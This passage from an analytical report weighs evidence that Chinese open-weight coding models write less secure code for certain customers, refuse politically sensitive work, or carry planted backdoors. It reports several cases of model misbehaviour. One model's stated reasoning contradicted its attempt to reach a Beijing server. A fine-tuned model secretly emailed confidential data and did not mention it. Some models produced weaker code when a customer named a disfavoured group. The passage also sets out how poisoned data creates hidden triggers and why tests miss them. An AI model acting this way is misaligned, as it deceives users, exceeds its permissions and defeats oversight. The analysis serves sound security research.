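Booz Allen Hamilton also doesn't say how many programs each percentage is based on. Its technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but it scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 customers, that would be seven or eight programs for each combination. With samples that small, a 5 percent change means nothing and a 20 percent change means little. The change for Qwen3-Coder could well be real, but readers can't judge this without knowing how many programs it is based on and how much they varied.

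Booz Allen attributes the missing scores to refusals. But 70 percent of the runs went unscored, while the refusal rates in the table average 35 percent, and those rates come from tasks chosen to provoke refusals. Some runs must have gone unscored for other reasons. The audits, for example, may have produced no new program to score.

Another problem with the comparison is that a console for managing a government agency's accounts may be a more elaborate program than one for an unspecified customer, with more places for a flaw. The obvious control is a Chinese government agency, which Booz Allen included among its 27 customers but for which it publishes no vulnerability figure. The 130 percent increase could therefore reflect how Qwen3-Coder responds to governments in general. Claude's improvement shows that a government customer doesn't have to make code worse, although Claude is only one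 model.

In some tests, Booz Allen replaced the short description with a longer one that described the model as an engineer at a US defence contractor whose code had to meet named security standards. The neutral version mentioned neither a country nor security, so any difference in results could come from the mention of the US or from the security standards.

Booz Allen also says that the models did not insert backdoors (hidden ways into the generated programs) and that it has no proof that the security flaws were intentional.

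The Chinese models didn't all score worse than the American one either. Help Net Security points out that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five. Booz Allen tested only one American model, so its results show little about American models as a group. The company also has an interest in the findings, because it promotes its own ability to test foreign models and calls for a ban on untrusted ones in government and critical infrastructure.

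### Attacks on running programs

Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models for other firms, measured security more directly. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same small web service, where users sign up, log in and store a private text. The task comes from BaxBench, a public benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, which runs each program and attacks it with ready-made exploits. Hirundo counted a program as hackable if at least one attack succeeded. The results therefore didn't depend on a judging model's opinion of the code, though the test would have missed any flaw that BaxBench has no attack for.

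Hirundo changed only the customer in the system prompt. It built 190 programs each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. It built another 380 with neutral prompts, half naming no customer and half naming a local football fan club. In a smaller test, it added an instruction to write secure code and built 70 programs for the US contractor and 140 with neutral prompts.

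It then repeated everything with a copy of the model that it had retrained to remove the political positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, an article on a Russian security news site, gives the rates for both models:

| What Hirundo compared | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable programs: US contractor v Chinese contractor | 70% v 59% | 56% v 55% |
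| Programs that leak private texts: Hong Kong group v neutral | 47% v 37% | 26% v 30% |
| Hackable programs, with the security instruction: US contractor v neutral | 74% v 59% | 49% v 48% |

The leak happened because the program checked that users had logged in, but not that the text they requested was their own, so anyone with an account could read everyone else's text. Like the bank's missing signature check, this is a common mistake, and more than a third of the neutral customer's programs had it too.

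Hirundo reports that all three gaps in the original model are statistically significant. The formula used above gives z values between 2.2 and 2.4, about as strong as CrowdStrike's result for Tibet, and Hirundo had far fewer comparisons to choose from. But each gap comes from a different comparison. The first compares the US contractor with the Chinese one, the second compares the Hong Kong group with the neutral customer, and the third uses the neutral customer again but adds the security instruction. Even without that instruction, four kinds of customer and two kinds of failure allow 12 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for 12 comparisons requires a z of about 2.9, and none of the three gaps reaches that. The gaps would be more convincing if Hirundo had committed to these comparisons in advance.

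Hirundo also picked this task from 11 candidates because it had shown the clearest gap in a small sample, as the anoni.net community (2026) notes in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. If the main experiment used only new programs, this choice doesn't distort the rates in the table, but it means we can infer little from them about the average task. A company that asked Qwen3-Coder for something else might well see a smaller gap or none.

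Hirundo also ran Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, over 1,840 of the programs with a set of rules from Meta. Semgrep flagged two of them, while BaxBench's attacks broke into 1,144. The result matters to any firm that relies on code scanners, though Antipov cautions that it reflects one set of rules and not Semgrep in general.

One of Luria's two larger claims is that the experiment proves the weakness is in the model's weights, which he says earlier studies could not show. But CrowdStrike had run DeepSeek-R1's published weights in the same way a year earlier. When the same model runs on the tester's own machine and only the customer's name changes, a difference in the results can hardly come from anything but the weights.

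The other claim is that removing the model's political alignment removed the weakness. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The gap between the US and Chinese contractors fell from 11 points to 1, but each gap has a standard error of about 5 points. The standard error of the change is about 7 points, which gives a z of only 1.4. The result with the security instruction is about as uncertain. Only the Hong Kong group's change, from 10 points above the neutral customer to 4 below, is statistically significant at the usual threshold, with a z of about 2.4.

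The retraining also seems to have altered more than the model's politics. With the security instruction, the share of hackable programs written for the neutral customer fell from 59 to 48 percent after retraining, although no political topic was involved. The anoni.net community reports that, in another comparison in Hirundo's appendix, the modified model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for the neutral customer. Hirundo attributes this remaining gap to the type of organisation rather than the country. The gap weakens the claim that political alignment was the whole cause. Hirundo has a direct interest in that claim because it sells the removal of such alignment.

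### How far the studies confirm one another

The results of all three studies agree in direction, but no study repeats another closely enough to confirm its numbers. Booz Allen reused CrowdStrike's wording, including the financial institution in Tibet, but tested a newer DeepSeek model. It says that topics such as Taiwanese independence led some models to refuse and others to write noticeably more vulnerable code, but it doesn't give vulnerability rates for those topics. Its only figure for DeepSeek, a rise of 5 percent for a US government agency, neither supports nor contradicts CrowdStrike's result for Tibet.

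The clearest overlap between studies is on Qwen3-Coder, where both Booz Allen and Hirundo found weaker code for customers connected with the US government. The effect was 130 percent in one study and 19 or 27 percent in the other, depending on the comparison. These results could both be right, because the studies may have tested different sizes of the model (Booz Allen doesn't say which it used) and a government agency is not the same kind of customer as a defence contractor. Qwen3-Coder's code probably varies with the customer on some tasks, but nobody has yet established by how much.

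By 1 November 2026 the anoni.net community had found no third-party replication of Hirundo's study and no response from the Qwen team. Antipov reported on 29 October that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions. These accounts could both be accurate if, for example, someone re-examined the published results without rerunning the experiment. Either way, the gaps Hirundo reported are still one company's measurements of its own experiment. Outsiders could test them fairly cheaply because the original model, the modified model and BaxBench are all public.

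CrowdStrike's prompts include a financial institution as the customer, with and without "based in the USA", and Booz Allen's include a US bank. Neither company has published a vulnerability rate for these prompts, which would be the most relevant result for a bank. A bank can't assume that its code would have the same rate as code for a Tibetan control system or a US government agency, or that it would be unaffected.

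### Refusals on political topics

The evidence that Chinese models treat political topics differently is much stronger for refusals. In CrowdStrike's test, DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while the Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace, the working text that some models produce before their answer. The trace often contained a detailed plan for the program, sometimes with a remark that the group was sensitive, but the answer was then a one-line refusal. Since CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

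Booz Allen tried to separate the effect of China-related subjects on models' responses from the effect of working for the US government. It asked models for tools to help American agencies with subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, and for similar tools aimed at Russia. For example, one prompt asked for software to detect a Chinese state hacking group, and its counterpart named a Russian one. A model that refused only the first request would be avoiding the subject of China.

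Booz Allen writes in the appendix that every Chinese model accepted the Russian version of the prompts and refused the Chinese version "in all cases". Its own refusal rates contradict this. Every Chinese model should have a rate of 100 percent if the rates cover only the China-related prompts, or 50 percent if they cover equal numbers of both versions, but the rates range from 8 percent for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80 percent for MiniMax M2.5. Booz Allen also describes 20 prompts with two versions each, but lists 11 prompts about China and nine about Russia. Two of the requests most likely to provoke a refusal, an app for Chinese whistleblowers and one for the Uyghur diaspora, have no Russian counterpart. The rates are still good evidence that Chinese models refuse such work more often than Claude does, but not that they always refuse it.

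Tests with plain questions had similar results. For a paper in *PNAS Nexus*, summarised by the anoni.net community, researchers asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

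The measured rate depends heavily on the test. Interpretic AI, a company that publishes its own modified version of Qwen3.8-27B, asked the same questions in Chinese and had a language model judge the answers. The judge classed 98 of the original model's 113 answers on sensitive topics (87 percent) as censored. Nous Research, an American AI lab that has also retrained Qwen3.8-27B, found propaganda in 22 percent of the original's answers on its own evaluation, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*. The two groups measured different things with different questions.

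These habits can pass into products that other companies build on a Chinese model. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, reports Hirundo's tests of decision models, small models that control what a larger AI system may answer, search for or do. The models rated how much requests should be restricted on a 100-point scale. A Qwen-based model from the American company Perplexity rated requests about China 16 points higher than comparable requests about other places. OpenAI's model showed almost no difference. Google's showed a 5-point difference, so this kind of bias doesn't require a Chinese base model. These results are also Hirundo's own measurements, and it publishes patches for the Qwen-based models.

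A refusal does a bank little harm, because the person who asked sees it at once. But refusals make tests of code security harder to interpret. If a model refuses nearly half the tasks for one customer, testers can examine code only from the rest. Those tasks may be easier or harder to code securely than the refused ones, which alone could raise or lower the vulnerability rate.

### An attempted upload to Beijing

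Cohere, a Canadian AI developer and potential rival of Alibaba, ran the best-known test of a Chinese model acting as an agent. In October 2026 it asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model's written reasoning stated that it would use no external tools, but the model then tried to send a short test string to a server in Beijing, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

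The incident shows that a self-hosted model can try to contact its developer's country without being told to. However, the data was only placeholder text, and the incident doesn't fit the pattern in the coding studies because the request was about malware, not a customer or topic that Beijing opposes.

Cohere then gave the model the beginning of a network command to complete. Some of the addresses it produced were for Alibaba's servers in China. Critics objected that supplying the beginning steered the model towards the behaviour, so the test couldn't show how often it happened unprompted. Cohere replied that the original attempt had involved no such help, and published its raw records and a script for reproducing the behaviour, as IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left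 over from training.

It was also very rare, occurring in fewer than one in 100,000 of the actions Cohere saw. At that rate, a service handling 10 million actions a week could still have up to 100 attempts each week.

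## Would a state plant such behaviour, or do the findings have an innocent cause?

An innocent cause fits the published coding results better than sabotage does, although nobody has shown what that cause is. Whether a state would plant a backdoor is a separate question, because tests like these might miss a well-made one.

CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code for a control system in Tibet, but says it doesn't have enough information to assess why. It tentatively suggests emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere.

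### Bad behaviour that spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with vulnerable code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that training on bad advice also caused it. After GPT-4o was trained on wrong answers about car maintenance, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

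The broader misbehaviour seems to come from the character the model adopts in training rather than from the flaws in the code themselves. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control from the original experiment in which the researchers presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and most of the broader misbehaviour disappeared. Without that explanation, the model had apparently taken on the character of an assistant that slips flaws into people's code unasked. Wang and colleagues found support for this in GPT-4o, where they identified a pattern of internal activity they called the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions.

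CrowdStrike suggests that training DeepSeek-R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line taught it to link words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative. Under this explanation, the model behaves negatively when those words appear in a coding prompt and writes less secure code.

CrowdStrike's explanation requires political training to lead to bad code. The experiments went in the other direction, starting with bad code or bad advice and ending with malicious answers to general questions. Wang and colleagues didn't count insecure code as misaligned in their scoring, so their results can't show whether political training leads to it. Patriotic stock answers also aren't much like advice to rob a bank.

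The original effect was also too broad to explain why only some customers get worse code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a narrower version. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned.

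The team then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When 20 percent of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time under standard conditions, but 22.3 percent of the time when the prompt asked for the answer in a format resembling the code examples. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a similar effect. Further training on good examples didn't reliably remove the problem. Wang and colleagues had restored good behaviour with about 200 such examples, but Dubiński and colleagues found that models could still misbehave after 10,000 if the prompt contained cues from the bad code.

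The model in these experiments learned to link fishing trips with harmful answers because the harmful examples happened to share that topic, which nobody had intended as a trigger. A developer could create a similar link by accident, so behaviour that appears only with a certain cue isn't by itself evidence that somebody planted it. But the researchers did write the harmful examples on purpose, and they measured malicious answers, not flaws in code. None of these papers describes training a model to censor political topics and then testing the security of its programs.

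### Censorship that stays in the weights

Chinese developers have a legal reason to train their models to censor content. CrowdStrike notes that China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI require services to adhere to "core socialist values". The measures also prohibit content that could undermine national unity.

To study how DeepSeek-R1 handles such topics, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after discarding any that one of three American models flagged as harmful. On a separate set of 30 questions for each of 96 sensitive topics, R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. It rarely refused outright, and in 97.3 percent of the censored answers in the main collection, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China.

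Censorship training could accidentally make a model's code less secure if it also teaches the model to skip reasoning. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. As they added more censored examples, the model also answered more science questions unrelated to China without reasoning first. CrowdStrike found that reasoning models generally write more secure code than other models of the same size, so R1's code could get worse if it reasons less when a prompt mentions Tibet. CrowdStrike could check this by comparing the length of R1's reasoning across prompts that name different customers.

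Naseh and colleagues also saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate sensitive articles. These two results fit the censorship explanation badly, because they suggest that direct questions trigger censorship and other tasks mostly don't, and CrowdStrike's prompts were coding tasks. However, R1 did refuse many of the coding tasks for Falun Gong.

DeepSeek also made a 70-billion-weight model by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. This model censored only 0.15 percent of the 10,030 prompts, yet CrowdStrike found that it often showed larger differences in code security than R1 did. That is hard to explain if censorship training caused the weaker code, because a model that hardly censors should then show less of the effect. Some of the effect may have come from Llama, which is American. Running CrowdStrike's prompts on the original Llama would show whether it did.

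The censorship also varies between copies of the same model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of a set of mostly Western models, but answers from the version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions about American politics, both versions answered much like the other models. A host can change the instructions or formatting around a prompt, so a result for one installation may not hold for another.

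### Differences that have nothing to do with politics

Any detail in a prompt can change a model's answer. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of coding agents, reviews earlier experiments in which small changes in wording measurably changed performance, including on security tasks.

The customer's description can also imply different requirements for the code. "For a cybersecurity company" implies that security matters. "For an industrial control system" may suggest older equipment on a closed network, where programmers often left out login checks. Models also learn from public code. A developer quoted in *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* (2026) expected GitHub's Copilot to suggest code "because it's common rather than good". If volunteers wrote most of the public code for small community groups, and security teams wrote most of the code for banks, a model could reproduce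 the difference in quality without any political training.

CrowdStrike's best-known figure, about 27 percent, doesn't show whether mentioning Tibet had any effect, because the prompt also mentioned an industrial control system. CrowdStrike hasn't published the rate for a control system with no location. If that rate was also about 27 percent, adding Tibet made no difference. Because the rate was missing, Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its most striking results.

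CrowdStrike's list of customers also includes one "run by the Islamic State", a group that models from any country probably associate with violence. If the code also got worse for that customer, that would point to negative associations in general. Chinese political training would be a likelier cause if the code got worse only for groups that Beijing opposes. CrowdStrike ran the Islamic State prompts but gives no rate for them.

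### The case for sabotage

To sabotage foreign code through a model, a state would need power over the developer, a workable method and a motive. It would also want to be able to deny having done so.

China has the legal power, at least on paper, to make AI developers help its intelligence services. Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to assist state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, calls the obligations ill-defined and open-ended, and sees the law as a shift from defence to offence. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* also describes citizens' duty to cooperate with the intelligence and security agencies.

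Article 7 lets the state demand help, but it doesn't mention AI models or sabotage, and it isn't evidence that the state has made such a demand. It also requires people to keep the secrets of intelligence work, so a developer who received such an order couldn't lawfully disclose it. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that Chinese laws may also compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist the intelligence services.

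Chinese officials can already get developers to change how a model behaves before its release. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that, under China's filing rules, developers give regulators lists of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and the regulators test the model. But the changes officials are known to require concern what a chatbot may say, and a demand for sabotage would probably come from a different agency and in secret.

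The easiest part of the case to support is that a state could plant such behaviour, because researchers have repeatedly trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger. Kaplan, whose company sells software for monitoring what AI agents do, fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion weights on a desktop computer. He used about 200 examples, half of them ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals. In the other half, the user mentioned confidential drug data, and the model emailed the data to an outside address before giving a helpful answer that didn't mention the email. A state with a whole laboratory could do far better.

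China would gain from access to foreign banks and government agencies, but so would any state with an intelligence service. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told Politico that CrowdStrike's research showed the Chinese Communist Party would use any available tool against American national security. Uren replied that this claim was not entirely justified on technical grounds. CrowdStrike measured only how secure the code was, so its results are not evidence of anyone's aims.

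The main attraction for a state may be deniability, since a planted flaw looks like an ordinary mistake. This resemblance also makes an accusation of sabotage hard to test, because someone who already suspects it can treat flawed code as evidence of sabotage and clean code as evidence that the trigger was absent.

Yet the behaviour that testers have measured would be poor sabotage, because refusals and broken programs draw attention to the prompts where a saboteur would least want it. A model trained to give Falun Gong insecure software should accept such requests, but R1 often refused them. A saboteur would also want the program to run, but R1's payment code for a Tibetan bank was not valid.

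### Reasons for a state to hold back

Proof that one Chinese model contained a planted backdoor would damage China's other developers, which compete for customers worldwide. Developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so researchers could keep testing old copies for years. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the law has already led foreign targets to scrutinise Chinese citizens and companies. A proven backdoor would greatly increase that scrutiny, although a government that expected to be able to deny responsibility might accept the risk.

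An insecure-code backdoor also gives the attacker little control. Chinese banks that download the model get the backdoor too. The attacker has to learn which organisation used the model, which program contains the flaw and whether a reviewer has fixed it. Any criminal who finds the flaw can also use it.

Intelligence services have cheaper ways into a network than a backdoored model. They can send a convincing email to an employee, use a stolen password or exploit a known flaw the target hasn't fixed. These methods let them choose the victim and can give access within days. A backdoored model is more attractive if a state wants possible access to thousands of organisations years later and doesn't yet know which ones will matter.

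### How states have tampered with products before

Both China's rivals and its friends have taken this kind of long-term risk before. From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments around the world. The agencies weakened many of the machines so that they could read customers' messages. The risk to the company's exports and to Switzerland's reputation for neutrality did not deter them. The full story became public only in 2020. The Soviet Union and China never trusted the company enough to buy its machines.

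Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, comes closer to a backdoor in a model's weights. The US National Security Agency designed it, and the American standards institute NIST approved it in 2006. Encryption needs numbers that nobody can guess. The generator keeps a secret number s and uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. It reveals most of sQ as output and uses sP to produce its next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the points made P equal to dQ and kept d. Then

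d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

so the holder of d can turn an output into the generator's next secret number and predict everything that follows. According to Kaplan, about 32 bytes of output would be enough. Nobody can tell from P and Q alone whether someone kept d, just as nobody can read a model's purpose from its weights.

Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that such a backdoor was possible. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that it was real, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. Kaplan does not call the story definitively confirmed. The design gave the holder of d exclusive access, but in 2012 somebody replaced the constant in firewalls made by the American company Juniper and exploited the weakness themselves.

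In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, which Uren describes as backed by the Russian government, the attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software without needing the company's cooperation. Thousands of customers installed the update, and the attackers then broke further into a much smaller number that interested them.

A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, then added a backdoor that only the holder of a private key could use. A Microsoft engineer found the backdoor in March 2024, within weeks of its release, while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was or whether a state was involved.

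These cases weaken the argument that a state wouldn't risk a valuable industry or wait years for a result. But they also make the measured coding flaws look less like an intelligence operation, because in each case the attackers kept some control, either through a secret that others lacked or by choosing which victims to pursue. A missing login check gives an attacker neither kind of control. An agent that downloads a script from the attacker's server, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, would fit these cases much better, because the attacker could decide what to send to each victim.

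### A culprit other than the developer

SolarWinds and XZ Utils also show that finding a backdoor in a product doesn't identify the person who put it there. The simplest way for an outsider to plant one in a language model is through its training data. Developers discussing Copilot worried that someone could deliberately fill public code repositories with insecure or malicious examples, according to *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants*. A company that collected this code would train on it without knowing it had been planted. In experiments, a few hundred poisoned documents have been enough to create simple backdoors.

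A Russian or criminal group could use this route to poison a Chinese model that American banks use, and the Chinese developer would get the blame. The developer could also introduce harmful data by accident. Dubiński and colleagues note that harmful data from either source would be diluted in a much larger amount of good data, the condition under which their models misbehaved only on cue.

Somebody could also change the model after its release. Kaplan notes that downloadable adapters, small files of extra weights, can alter a model's behaviour, and that an intruder with access to a computer could replace the whole model with a backdoored copy. If a bank found a backdoor in a Qwen model, it would first need to compare its copy with the one Alibaba published. If the two matched, the bank still wouldn't know whether Alibaba, one of its employees or a poisoned dataset was responsible.

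### China's warning about Claude Code

China has made a similar accusation against an American company. On 8 July 2026 its National Vulnerability Database, a platform affiliated with the industry ministry, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It said the tool could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without their consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. The warning covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 and advised users to uninstall them or upgrade, Reuters' *China asks users to update Claude Code over 'backdoor' security risk* (2026) reports.

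The allegation had begun with a Reddit post the week before. According to The Decoder, if the user's connection went through a proxy (an intermediary server), Claude Code checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone and whether the proxy's address belonged to a Chinese domain or AI laboratory. It then recorded the result by changing the date format and the apostrophe in "Today's date is", a phrase in the instructions sent to the model. Users would see nothing unusual, but Anthropic could read the signal. The post said Anthropic had also disguised the code that did this.

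Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and many developers there use it through intermediaries. Before the official warning, Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, replied on X that the feature was an experiment launched in March to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation, in which another developer trains a model on Claude's answers. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections and would remove the feature in the next day's release. Anthropic didn't respond when Reuters and the news agency AFP asked for comment on the warning.

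In *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Huang places the warning in a wider commercial dispute. Anthropic had been accusing Alibaba and other Chinese laboratories of illicit distillation since February, and Alibaba had told employees that it would ban Claude Code at work from 10 July. The Chinese security company Antiy took the suspicion further in *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, looking for connections between the hidden markers and Anthropic's research papers.

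The feature sat in the software around Claude, not in the weights, so it was not a model backdoor. None of these reports says that it made Claude's code less secure. But it was hidden, it responded to signs that the user was in China, and the company had added it on purpose. A user exposed it by examining the software about three months after the first affected version came out, and an employee then confirmed its purpose. Nobody can examine a model's weights line by line, so a similar accusation against a model would be much harder to settle.

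### Evidence that would point to a backdoor

How far a finding should change anyone's mind depends on how much likelier it is under one explanation than the other:

new odds of sabotage = old odds × (probability of the finding if sabotaged ÷ probability if innocent)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a model is sabotaged. A modest rise in flaws for certain customers might have a 60 percent chance of appearing if there is sabotage and a 30 percent chance if there isn't. The odds then become 2 to 99, a probability of about 2 percent. Suppose instead that the model sends data to the same unknown server whenever a prompt names a certain bank. If this has a 50 percent chance of happening under sabotage and a 1 in 10,000 chance otherwise, the odds become about 50 to 1.

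A sharp trigger would therefore be better evidence of deliberate planting than a change in an average. In SilentCall, the agents with planted backdoors uploaded credentials in almost every triggered case and almost never otherwise. CrowdStrike, by contrast, describes its finding as a long-term average. Even a sharp trigger could be accidental if the cue has a natural link to bad examples, as fishing did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment. It would be harder to explain as an accident if the cue were an arbitrary string, or the name of one bank but not its competitors.

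A saboteur would also need a flaw that works reliably, and would prefer one that only the attacker can exploit. The severe flaws in R1's websites for a Uyghur group varied from one version to the next. In 35 percent of the versions, for example, the model stored passwords insecurely or without the usual protection. Such varied carelessness suggests a general drop in quality, whereas the same unusual weakness in every program would suggest design. Alibaba's model did try to contact a Beijing server in Cohere's test, but this was extremely rare and had no known trigger.

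Training data could settle the matter more directly. If a developer's files contained pairs of identical tasks, with flawed code for one customer and sound code for another, the pairs would probably not be there by chance. Investigators would still have to find out who put them there. A leaked order or a credible account from an employee could reveal this, much as the Snowden documents strengthened the case against Dual_EC_DRBG.

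There is no public evidence that anyone deliberately planted a backdoor in a released Chinese model. Kaplan looked for signs that a state had required its laboratories to include one and found none as of June 2026. This lack of evidence is only a weak reason to believe that no backdoor exists, because the training data are private, Chinese law would forbid a developer to reveal an intelligence request, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never activate the backdoor.

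## Why can a model pass ordinary tests and still hide a trigger?

A test exposes a backdoor only if a prompt contains the trigger, the model then produces the payload, and the tester recognises it. Let t be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, f the chance that the model produces the payload when the trigger is there, and d the chance that the tester notices. If the prompts are independent and the payload never appears without its trigger, the chance of at least one detection in n prompts is

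1 − (1 − t × f × d)ⁿ

If t is zero, the chance is zero however many prompts the tester sends. In most ordinary tests t is zero or close to it.

### Benchmarks and acceptance tests

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic checks on the answers. Its prompts rarely identify the customer, so a backdoor triggered by a bank's name would stay dormant. Most benchmarks also check whether a program works, not whether it is secure, so they could miss a planted flaw even if the trigger were present.

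Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't help. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except when a trigger is present. A tester who has seen only trigger-free prompts has to give both models the same estimated risk, and so must be wrong about at least one. Let u be the share of prompts that contain the trigger in real use, and L the increase in the harm rate when it is present. For at least one of the two models, the tester's average error after n prompts is no smaller than

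(uL/4)(1 − t)ⁿ

When t is zero, sending more test prompts (raising n) doesn't reduce the minimum error. For example, if a bank's name appears in every working prompt (u = 1) but no test prompt (t = 0), and makes flaws 30 percentage points more common, the error is at least 7.5 points whether the tester sends ten prompts or ten million. Srivastava built the unsafe model as a worst case and doesn't claim that typical models contain such a trigger.

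Acceptance tests, which a firm runs before it approves a product, also use too few samples. Booz Allen Hamilton says most companies' procurement checks run each version of a prompt once, though it cites no survey. In Booz Allen's own tests, the same model with the same trigger refused in one run and wrote weaker code in another. A single prompt would have missed FloatDoor's planted backdoor about half the time, even with the exact trigger.

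The tester may also see the payload and not recognise it. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* gives the example of a one-character typo in a software package's name, which could make a program install the wrong package. Models also get package names wrong by accident, so a tester who noticed the typo would probably record it as an ordinary error.

### Secret strings

Suppose the trigger is a meaningless string of tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 of them. A tester who sends a million prompts a day can try every one-token string in under three hours. Trying all 10¹⁰ two-token strings would take 27 years, and trying all 10¹⁵ three-token strings would take about 2.7 million years. This is with only one prompt per string, so a payload that appeared only some of the time would take longer to find.

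This arithmetic assumes that only the exact string works, but trained backdoors can also activate without it. SilentCall's hidden upload appeared on a few percent of ordinary prompts when the researchers raised the randomness of the output. A tester might find a backdoor this way but can't rely on it, because the attacker can make the trigger more exact by training the model on near misses.

### Triggers that a tester can name

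If the trigger is a country, a sector, a firm's name or a date, the tester can include it in every prompt. Suppose the model produces its payload 8 percent of the time when the trigger is present, and the tester always recognises the payload. If one test prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, the tester needs about 37,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the payload at least once. If every prompt contains the trigger, the tester needs only 36.

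Booz Allen Hamilton's list of 27 versions of the customer includes a US bank, a drug company and a power-grid operator, which shows how ordinary such triggers are. Date triggers are also easy to test for, since a tester can put a future date in the prompt. They need to try only a few dates to find a trigger that starts working in a certain year and stays active.

A trigger that combines several conditions is much harder to find than one with a single condition. Suppose a tester lists 200 organisations, 50 topics, 120 months and 20 programming languages. Testing each of these 390 items separately, with 36 prompts apiece, takes about 14,000 prompts. If the trigger is one particular organisation together with one topic, one month and one language, there are 24 million possible combinations, and the same test takes 864 million prompts. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* points out that large-scale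 prompt tests can also miss a model trained to misbehave only under a specific system prompt, because it acts normally until someone puts it in a certain kind of application. A bank can narrow the search more than a public tester can, because it knows its own system prompts, its own name and the languages its developers use, and can ignore most of the other combinations.

Some triggers are situations that no single word identifies. A reader commenting under the same post imagines a model that recognises when a military decision maker is using it in a war, and then gives advice that creates 5 to 10 percent more logistics work. A tester could write this scenario only after thinking of it, and would then need many answers to notice so small an effect.

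### Payloads that look like ordinary flaws

If the payload is an upload to a strange server, one sighting is enough to start an investigation. Insecure code is harder to judge because models write flawed code for everyone, so the tester has to compare rates. The number of answers needed for each version of the prompt is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

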